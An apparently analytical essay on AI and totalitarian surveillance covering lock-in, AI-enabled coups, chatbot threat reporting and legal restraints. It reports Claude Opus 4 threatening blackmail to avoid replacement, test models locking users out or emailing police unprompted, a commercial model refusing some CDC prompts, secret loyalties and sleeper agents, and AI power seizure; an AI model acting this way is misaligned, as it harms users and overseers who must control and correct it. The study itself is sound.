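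Freer countries also make it harder for a totalitarian state to last, because they can defeat it in war and their wealth shows its leaders and citizens what they are missing. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, which is why Caplan considered world government especially dangerous. Long before current AI, he guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand.

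### Rule that doesn't depend on people

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve the succession problem. AGI could do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument has roughly three parts. First, computers can store information almost indefinitely, because they can keep many copies and correct any that develop errors. A regime could therefore preserve an AI system that understood its founder's goals in great detail. If later systems began to drift, it could restart the original and ask what the founder would have wanted. Second, AI systems could do the work of government and defence, so the regime would not have to persuade each new generation of officials to believe in it. Third, if the regime had overwhelming power over everyone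 else, nobody could force it to change. They conclude that such institutions could probably pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

They argue that this would be technically feasible, but do not predict that it will happen. The first part of the argument is the strongest, since people already know how to keep digital files intact. The second is less certain, because it assumes developers can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. The third requires one regime, or an alliance of regimes, to defeat or absorb all its rivals.

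A regime could last for decades with much less than this. Amodei and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, both argue that rulers could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse their orders. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a stand-off with a rival replaces soldiers with robots. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. The head of state can then order the robots to do something illegal, and some will comply.

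Seizing power wouldn't require a fully automated military. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Strikes and civil disobedience could also fail if AI did the strikers' jobs. After taking power, the ruler could replace their supporters, leaving no inner circle to plot a coup.

These hypothetical scenarios require AI far beyond what existed when Forethought wrote them, including robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought also expects people to resist giving a leader such complete control, but thinks the resistance could fail in a crisis, when any delay would look dangerous.

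A ruler who doesn't need people also has less reason to treat them well. Vinge doubted that ubiquitous law enforcement would win, because he thought a modern economy depends on millions of creative people who have to feel free. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), describes how AI could end that dependence. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have needed other people's labour, and modern states have needed educated workers and large armies. If AI and robots could replace these workers and soldiers, a country's wealth and military strength would no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have less reason to pay for schools and welfare, or to keep democratic institutions that limit their power.

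Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom. Many countries care for pensioners who will never work again, so people don't support welfare only because they need workers. But a regime's dependence on workers matters a great deal for zero tolerance. A dictator who punished half the workforce today would ruin the economy, but could punish as many people without that damage if machines did the work.

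### What a ruler can't find out

Rulers also need to know what is going on, and fear makes this harder. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma". The more power a ruler has over people, the more reason they have to fake loyalty, and the harder it is for the ruler to tell who is actually loyal. The Stasi recruited its informers partly to get around this problem. Officials hide things too. A governor who missed a production target may report that he met it, and his superior may pass the figure on because it makes them both look good.

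AI could help with some of this by comparing the governor's figures with satellite pictures of his factories, and it would have no career to protect. Total surveillance could also record what people say at home, where someone who praises the government in every email would find it harder to keep up a pretence.

People who know they are being recorded will try to say only what is safe. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make a dictator's view of the world less accurate. A system trained on censored news and the statements of frightened people will reproduce what people have learned to say, and the ruler may trust it more than a human adviser because it looks objective. Democracies have other ways to correct these errors, such as elections and a free press.

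It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Lee and colleagues showed that a language model can infer people's politics from what they write on other subjects, but those people had no particular reason to hide their views. To test such a system on frightened people, the police would need to know their real beliefs, which those people would hide. The police could check the predictions against later behavior, such as joining a protest, but if surveillance prevented nearly all protests, they would have little to check against.

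Bad information also matters less to a ruler who doesn't depend on the public. If robots guard the palace, a ruler can be completely wrong about public opinion and still survive. Mistakes about physical things are more dangerous. A ruler who believes false reports about missiles may start a war and lose it, which has ended such regimes before.

### Whether the machines would stay loyal

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) doubts that any state will be able to control autonomous AI. Legal systems classify what people do as legal or illegal and punish people who break the law. An AI system isn't a legal person and doesn't fear punishment, so Veitch argues that its actions fall outside both categories. One example is AI agents that are hard for a government to supervise because they run on decentralised computer networks and handle their own money.

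According to Veitch, authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies. Even the most autocratic government can't protect itself from a global market crash or stop pollution from crossing its borders, and Veitch expects it to have similar trouble with AI. States also weaken themselves by letting AI take over their basic functions. In 2021, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to governments, said the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

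This argument is more convincing about AI escaping the law than about AI escaping force. A dictator could send police to seize the computers an AI system runs on without first deciding whether the system has legal personality. Seizing them would be difficult if the system ran on thousands of machines abroad, or if the police couldn't function without it. The comparison with market crashes can also support the opposite conclusion, since many autocracies have survived them.

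A more specific threat is that a ruler's own machines might obey someone else. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. Those systems could help design the next generation and pass the loyalties on, until armies were using AI that would follow the company head's orders in a coup. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they can act on them. At the time of the report, such deception was basic and easy to detect, but Forethought expects that better AI could make it much harder to detect.

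Hackers could also take control of the machines, or the AI systems could turn out to have goals of their own and seize power. To take over a human army, a conspirator has to win over many soldiers one at a time, and any of them might report the plot. But if a million robots run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker control them all.

A ruler can reduce this danger by keeping human soldiers alongside the robots, or by buying systems from several companies that don't trust one another. But then other people could again refuse orders. A ruler who replaced everyone would have to use one AI system to check another's loyalty, and would need some reason to trust the first.

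## Would AI systems have their own reasons to monitor people?

In most of the scenarios so far, people decide whom AI systems watch. An AI system could have three kinds of reason to monitor someone. A person or company may have told it to. It may have an instrumental reason, meaning that monitoring helps it reach some other goal, such as staying switched on. Or its makers may have given it the goal of protecting people. AI systems now do nearly all their monitoring on instruction, although some models have reported people without being told to.

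### When chatbot companies call the police

OpenAI and Anthropic both scan their users' conversations for signs of violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT. Automated systems, including AI models that reason about text, look for possible breaches of the rules. When they flag a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach that leads to a ban, or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police only if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

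In June 2025, these systems flagged a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before apparently committing suicide. OpenAI then discovered that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

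The two sides disagree about why nobody called the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI's safety team wanted to refer the case and company leaders overruled it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* counts 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting.

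On either account, the software flagged the future attacker and people at OpenAI chose not to act, much like the officers who switched off their plate readers. But this doesn't show that the software can predict murders. OpenAI hasn't said how many other users the software flagged for similar conversations, and nearly all of them presumably never hurt anyone.

OpenAI has since made it easier to refer a case to the police. Its reviewers can now do so even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. She sent her letter about two weeks after the shooting and dated some of the changes to "several months ago", so those changes came before the shooting.

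Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is around one referral per million users, or fewer. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence, and to suspend users temporarily if this happens repeatedly.

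OpenAI reports suspected child abuse far more often than threats of violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with two or three police referrals a day for violence. American law requires companies to report child abuse images they find, and software can recognise known images by matching them against a database. Somebody has to judge whether a user who threatens violence means it.

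That judgment can be hard. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a woman who told Claude in September 2026 that she would attack a sheriff's office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. She said the conversation was a diary. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, and police arrested her on a felony charge. Nobody can know whether she would have carried out the attack. In August, a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police about him too, but they didn't arrest him.

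These changes are mostly company policy. In June 2026, Canada's government introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful conversations and offer help to users in a crisis. Officials told CNA that Parliament could take a year to pass it and that setting up the new regulator would take another 18 months (*Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*). *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) supports the bill but warns that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police.

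Lawsuits may push companies in that direction anyway. A company that reports a harmless user may face one angry customer, whereas OpenAI now faces 38 lawsuits over one user it didn't report. OpenAI already says it has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to help commit violence. Its enforcement of that one rule may come close to zero tolerance as defined here, although users can appeal. The reasons for all of this monitoring belong to the company, its customers and the courts, since a classifier that flags a threat has no interest in the outcome.

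### Reporting people without being told to

Some models have gone further than their instructions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card describes tests in which users did something seriously wrong while the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic says this appeared only in tests that gave the model special instructions and unusually broad access to tools.

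*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models without telling them to take initiative. It used 303 fictional cases set in companies, schools and police forces, each with 11 documents. An AI agent had to summarise the documents and could also send emails. Its instructions told it to act according to its values but didn't mention reporting anyone.

Some of the documents contained evidence of a public danger. In one, home batteries were catching fire and a manager asked a chatbot for wording that avoided "fire", "hazard" and "recall". Others involved minor breaches, such as using a company's computers for a personal project. The rest were about private matters, such as an employee's religion or search for another job.

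Four of the ten models reported nobody. Four others reported people in a small percentage of cases. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, reported people in more than 35 percent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90 percent. Gemini emailed outsiders in 55 percent of the company cases about productivity. Those cases included an employee planning a holiday during working hours.

In some of the emails, however, Gemini reported the employer for spying on staff. The paper's abstract gives a much lower range, at least 3 to 30 percent, for how often models such as Gemini reported users, so the higher figure may include many reports about somebody else.

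Jeong and colleagues then had another model rewrite the agent's instructions to encourage reporting, which cost less than $12. With the new instructions, almost all the models reported people in more than 75 percent of cases. An employer who wants a model to inform on people therefore doesn't need one that already tends to do so.

The experiment is also evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable AI will have its own reasons to monitor people. All ten models were given the same documents, and their behaviour ranged from never reporting to nearly always reporting. The difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. The models also came across the evidence while doing an assigned task, not by looking for offenders. However, an assistant that reads all of a person's files and messages will find a great deal this way.

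When models do report something unprompted, they seem to object mainly to serious harm, which can include surveillance. In a test from *Why did my model do that?*, a model had to improve a fundraising email to investors for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to watch and target a population. The model sometimes added a warning to the email.

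Developers generally regard this behaviour as a fault. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that they could instead train models to do it well, by investigating further and claiming only what the evidence supports. AI agents inside a technology company can read files and messages that no outside inspector sees, so they might notice misconduct that everyone else would miss. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that the law would have to settle who is liable for a machine's wrongful report. Models don't face the career risk that gives human whistleblowers some reason to be careful, and millions of copies could make the same mistake on the same day.

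### Self-interest

The classic argument that AI would act in its own interest comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. It could do so without fearing death, simply by working out that it can't win games while it is off.

Bostrom developed this into the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Neither writer lists monitoring people as a separate goal, but it could serve several of the goals they do list. A system that knows who might switch it off, rewrite its goals or build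 a rival can act before they do.

A simple model shows whom such a system would watch. Let p be the chance that a person or organisation seriously harms the system in the next year, L the loss if that happens, and c the cost of watching them for a year. If watching would let the system prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Suppose the system values its survival as much as $1 trillion of resources. The chances in the table are invented, but the order is plausible.

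| Target | Chance of serious harm in a year | Most that a year's watching is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that could build a rival AI | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| A plant that makes advanced chips | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| One AI researcher | 1 in 100 million | $10,000 |
| One person chosen at random | 1 in 1 trillion | $1 |

The system would start by monitoring the laboratories and chip plants, where it could justify spending enormous sums. It could also justify watching each researcher on video at one frame per second, which would cost about $1,577 a year at the current prices estimated earlier. It would have no reason to watch a random person, because even reading a transcript of everything that person said would cost $2.30 and be worth only $1.

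This last result depends heavily on price. With Google's older and cheaper model, the same transcript would cost 77 cents to read, and monitoring what everyone on Earth says would become worthwhile, even though the system's opinion of ordinary people hadn't changed. When monitoring is cheap, even a tiny risk can justify the cost, so the system has reason to monitor more people.

The incentive to watch widely also depends on the system's strength, and is greatest when the system is strong enough to spy safely but people could still defeat it. A weak system that humans can easily switch off has a lot to lose if they catch it spying, so c should include the risk of discovery. It might do best to watch only its own developers, or nobody. If a much stronger system ran on computers all over the world and controlled its own defences, so that every chance in the table were a million times lower,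 watching a researcher would be worth one cent a year, and watching a laboratory $10,000.

An AI system's overwhelming superiority could still be bad for people. A system that controlled every chip plant wouldn't have to read the engineers' emails, but it would have taken the plants from the people who had controlled them. It might also find it easier to kill people who could threaten it than to watch them. Omohundro and Bostrom were much more worried about this kind of outcome than about surveillance.

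There is some experimental evidence that a model can use private information to protect itself. In a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

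Anthropic built the scenario so that the model had little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It also supplied the compromising emails, so the test shows how a system could use surveillance records if it had them, but not that a model would spy on people to find such material.

### Threats and deviations

A self-interested system would care about threats to itself, and most deviations don't threaten it. Suppose a chip engineer has never broken a rule, while her neighbour shoplifts, drives too fast and smokes cannabis. On this argument, the system would watch the engineer closely and ignore the neighbour.

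The argument therefore gives a reason for extensive surveillance but not for zero tolerance. Punishing petty offences would take resources and might turn harmless people into enemies. Like a ruler who cares only about power, the system might just keep the shoplifter's offences on file.

An AI system could have an indirect interest in public order, because riots might damage its power supply. That would give it a reason to suppress riots and sabotage, but it is hard to see how the same reason would apply to minor deviations such as chewing gum.

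### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts the instrumental convergence thesis, the premise that systems with almost any goal would pursue the same intermediate goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to work out which choices a superintelligent system with randomly chosen desires would tend to make. If the thesis were right, most such systems should protect themselves and gather resources.

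Gallow finds that the system leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and leave it more options later. Of these, only preserving its desires is on Bostrom's list. Gallow doesn't find a general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. A system with random desires might, for example, want to be switched off.

A small example shows the tendency to keep options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the system can choose among three others. If the system ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite has a 75 percent chance of being behind the second door. This is a real bias, but a quarter of such systems would still take the first door. Gallow concludes that biases like these support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

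Defenders of the thesis can reply that companies train AI systems to finish long and difficult tasks rather than choosing their goals at random, and a system can't finish a task after somebody switches it off. Training could therefore produce more self-preservation than Gallow's random method does. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how developers train their systems, and developers could also train them to accept being switched off. The type of task matters too, since a system that has to translate a manual by Friday gains nothing from watching a chip plant.

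In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that information can't lower the expected value of a rational agent's decision if getting and using it takes no resources, because the agent can always ignore it. An AI system with almost any goal would therefore have no reason to refuse such information about people.

But by the same reasoning, information that couldn't change the agent's decision has no value to it. A paperclip-making system would learn something from seeing what a pensioner had for breakfast, but it would make the same paperclips either way. Good's theorem also applies only to free information, so it explains why a system might look through existing records but not why it would install a camera in the pensioner's kitchen, which would take resources.

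Gallow's objection therefore weakens the claim that nearly every advanced AI would monitor people out of self-interest. Some still might, especially systems with ambitious, long-term goals and reasons to expect resistance. Whether future systems will be like that is an empirical question that the blackmail test does not settle, though it gives reason for concern.

### Care

A system could also monitor people for their own good. Writers have imagined this for decades, usually as a way to prevent a catastrophe when no one else could be trusted to do it.

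In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "Sysop", short for system operator, a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter around us. It would stop one person from interfering with another's body, mind or property without consent, much as an ordinary operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory. People could otherwise do whatever they liked. Yudkowsky came to regard the document as out of date.

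In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to a powerful worldwide surveillance network and control of many robots. Its main purpose would be to delay the Singularity until people understood it better, so it would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened this plan. It would also work to end disease and scarcity. Goertzel wanted it to avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

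The philosopher Émile P. Torres shares Bostrom's fear that new technologies could make mass destruction easy, but objects to relying on state surveillance because those technologies also weaken states' ability to enforce the law. Torres therefore concludes that the only plausible solution is a world government run by a friendly superintelligence, under a new social contract between it and humanity.

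In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. In one, called "benevolent dictator", an AI governs the whole world with extreme surveillance, and most people approve. It divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, including ones devoted to religion, art and pleasure, and people can move between them. Everyone must obey a few universal rules, and each sector adds its own. Rule-breakers go to a prison sector for retraining, unless the penalty is immediate death.

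| Scenario | What it would forbid | What would remain free |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Interfering with someone's body, mind or property without consent | Everything else |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Technology that threatens its plan, such as a premature superintelligence | Most of ordinary life |
| Torres's world government | Above all, using powerful technology for mass violence | Depends on the social contract |
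| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | Harming others, making weapons or building a rival AI, plus each sector's own rules | Whatever the chosen sector allows |

All four would need to watch nearly everyone, or nearly everything that could become a weapon, but none has a worldwide rule against minor behavior such as chewing gum. The Sysop would come closest to perfect enforcement because it would block every forbidden act before it happened, but it has few rules. Someone who never tried to hit anybody could live under it without ever noticing it.

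Tegmark's version leaves the most room for zero tolerance of minor deviations, since a strict religious sector could punish every missed prayer. Residents could leave, which makes the sector very different from a national government with the same rules. But a child born there would have to learn that leaving was possible and want to leave.

Short rules can also cover more than they seem to. A Sysop that prohibited all harm without consent would have to decide whether cigarette smoke, a loud party or a cruel remark counted as harm. Greater intelligence wouldn't settle this, just as it wouldn't settle what counts as "unreasonable" noise under the law. Whoever chose the definition of harm would determine how much of daily life the system policed.

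The danger grows if the AI protects people from themselves as well as from one another. Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* shows where that could lead. Its robots must guard humans from harm, so they take over every task that might hurt someone, until people have almost nothing left to do. They perform brain surgery on anyone who remains unhappy. The robots do this because their goal makes every small risk a deviation, not because they are cruel or fear rebellion.

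Care is therefore the only one of the three reasons that could, by itself, lead an AI to police trivial behaviour. A self-interested system would ignore a man who climbs mountains alone, but a system that wanted to keep him as safe as possible might stop him unless its makers had also taught it to value his freedom. A company that trained a model mainly to prevent injuries and lawsuits might unintentionally fail to teach it that.

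Nobody has yet built anything like these four systems. The companies' current monitoring already involves a small version of the trade-off. OpenAI's new restrictions on information about past mass attacks apply whatever a user's reason for asking. A historian researching a massacre will get less detail than before because a few other people might imitate it.

### Cruelty to digital minds

One argument for near-total monitoring is that it could stop people from torturing digital minds. If computers can one day run conscious programs, such as detailed copies of human brains, anyone with the right software could torture them at home without the neighbours hearing. The victims couldn't escape, and they couldn't call for help unless the owner connected them to the outside world.

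The number of victims could also be enormous. Suppose someone runs a thousand copies of one mind on a garage computer at the speed of a human brain. In one eight-hour night, the copies would together experience 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, of suffering. On a faster computer, they could experience centuries of suffering in the same time.

Some people conclude that close surveillance is the only way to prevent this, and would accept it for that reason. Only law enforcement would need access to the recordings. The law might instead give people strong privacy rights over their own computers, which would let them treat the minds inside however they like.

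The moral argument has a precedent in child abuse laws. Most countries let officials enter a home if they suspect that someone is abusing a child there, because the child can't rely on the parents for protection. If a digital mind could suffer as much as a child, it would be hard to justify protecting it less. Zero tolerance might even be attractive for this kind of cruelty.

It is hard to know which programs can suffer, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. A video game character may scream without feeling anything, and a program that silently sorts data might conceivably be in pain. Police using an unreliable test could raid thousands of harmless gamers and miss someone who was torturing a conscious program. If conscious programs turned out to be impossible, the surveillance would protect nobody.

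Even if the minds were real, protecting them wouldn't require a camera in every bedroom. If running a mind took rare and powerful chips, governments could license those chips and inspect the computers that contained them. If an ordinary phone could run one, inspectors would need access to everyone's phone. That still wouldn't record what people said over dinner, but it would expose most of their messages and photographs.

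An AI system that cared about suffering might find this argument more persuasive than people do, especially if digital minds came to outnumber humans. But the inspections would threaten these minds' privacy. To check whether a copy of a person was in pain, an inspector might have to examine its internal states, which could mean reading its thoughts.

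## What could stop the capability from becoming such a regime?

A government that could afford total surveillance might still be unable to introduce it. Judges could forbid it, towns could take down their cameras, and AI companies could refuse to supply the software. How well each restraint works depends on which of the four steps of monitoring it blocks and who could remove it.

| Restraint | Step it mainly blocks | Who could remove or avoid it | How it has held up |
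|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live identification in public | Identifying | EU lawmakers; national governments, through the exceptions | Hungary passed a conflicting law within weeks |
| Fourth Amendment | Recording | The Supreme Court; agencies that buy data instead of demanding it | Covers phone location records, but not clearly those for sale |
| Towns cancelling plate readers | Recording | The next town council | About 150 places in eight months, out of thousands |
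| An AI company's refusal | Interpreting | The customer, by changing supplier | The Pentagon blacklisted the company |
| A model trained to refuse | Interpreting and responding | The developer, or anyone with another model | Hardly tested |
| Detectors that answer one question | Interpreting | Whoever controls the software | Rare outside airports |

### Europe's ban on live identification

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places by their faces or other physical features. Police may still film in those places.

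There are three exceptions. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime, such as murder, armed robbery and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. National law has to permit the search, and a judge or independent authority has to approve it. In an emergency, police can start before requesting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

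These rules would stop police from using live searches to enforce zero tolerance of petty offences, because no judge could approve a search for someone chewing gum. London's live facial recognition would probably break the rules too, but they don't apply there because Britain has left the EU.

The ban covers only live identification, and police who search recorded footage face looser conditions. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security, and Barez and colleagues point out that the scope of this exemption is open to interpretation. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies for breaking the rules.

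Hungary soon tested the ban. In March 2025, its parliament outlawed Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was only a petty offence. Huge crowds still marched in Budapest that June. The police later announced that they would not penalise the participants, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

Lawmakers can also change the law to allow more surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's bulk interception of messages in 2018, but Parliament had already passed a new law that allowed it to continue. In 2024, a working group of senior EU and national officials made 42 recommendations, which included storing communications data in bulk and giving states a way around encryption. Barez and colleagues note that the public saw the recommendations only because someone leaked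 them.

### The Fourth Amendment and the data market

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures", and police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. Congress can't repeal it by an ordinary vote, so it is harder to remove than the EU's ban. But it restricts only surveillance that the courts consider a search.

For decades, the Supreme Court held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception, ruling five to four that police should have had a warrant when they obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from a phone company.

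That ruling covers records the government demands, and agencies have assumed that it doesn't cover records they buy. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An agency with enough money may therefore be able to buy records of a whole city's movements, even though a detective needs a judge's permission to get one suspect's from a phone company. In 2024, the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

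This gap in the law mattered less when people had to read the records. Each purchased record may be harmless by itself, but Amodei argues that AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Although the law has not changed, the records it leaves unprotected have become more valuable.

### Towns that took down their cameras

Flock Safety's number-plate cameras spread through contracts with individual towns, and the towns can end those contracts. NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) counted at least 30 places that had ended their contracts or switched off their cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026. Many city officials had found that they were sharing data more widely than they knew, and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched it.

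Cancellations then accelerated. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* reports that 149 cities and counties cancelled, rejected or deactivated the cameras from January to August 2026, more than half of them in August.

Politicians from both parties joined the backlash. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that Florida barred plate readers from state highways after its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said a drive to a petrol station was "none of the government's damn business". Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract after an audit alleged that officers had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

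Misuse by police officers also damaged the system's reputation, and people can object to that misuse without fearing totalitarianism. Fortune (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that found more than 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers, including some who had tracked former partners.

Still, the backlash has removed only a small part of the network. Flock operates in more than 6,000 cities, so 149 is about one in forty. DeFlock, a campaign whose volunteers map plate readers, listed 76,000 of them in February and 143,000 by the autumn. Volunteers may have been finding old cameras as well as new ones, but the map shows no decline. Westland, a Detroit suburb, ended its contract for 29 cameras in July, but Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026) reports that more than 100 police agencies in the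 state use them, so a driver from Westland may still pass one in the next town.

Some towns have also found it hard to switch the cameras off, because Flock owns them. Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (2026) describes how the police chief of Plymouth, Minnesota, waited more than a week for a reply to the city's cancellation and then had his staff unplug the cameras. In nearby Dayton, the police removed theirs, but a camera went back into service without the city's permission.

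A later council can reverse any of these decisions, especially one made for reasons other than privacy. Oberlin, Ohio, dropped Flock because the price had gone up, so the city might sign with a cheaper company.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that has the records still needs software to interpret them, and the supplier can refuse to provide it. The biggest test of this restraint so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense.

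American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in the Pentagon's terms.

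Much of the argument about surveillance was over the word "lawful". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal anyway, DW reported. Amodei replied that some of it is legal because the law hasn't caught up with AI. Both could be right if Parnell was thinking of wiretaps and Amodei of purchased records. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that legal wording in the Pentagon's proposed compromise would let the military ignore the safeguards at will.

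Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Amodei wrote that they may prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to control them.

The Pentagon also objected to a private company having any say. Parnell argued that the Pentagon's request would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials answerable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

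This argument deserves weight even from people who fear surveillance, because a company that can veto a policy they hate can also veto one they voted for. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation. It said the Pentagon was free to hire another company, and Amodei offered to help with the switch.

Instead, the Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

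### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Lin also noted that two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

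On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

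The judges seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that it couldn't, because the usage policy was only a contract and Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. But before delivering a model, a company can train it to refuse certain tasks. This had already caused trouble in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. So Anthropic may have been able to shape what a model would do even if it had no control over the model after delivery.

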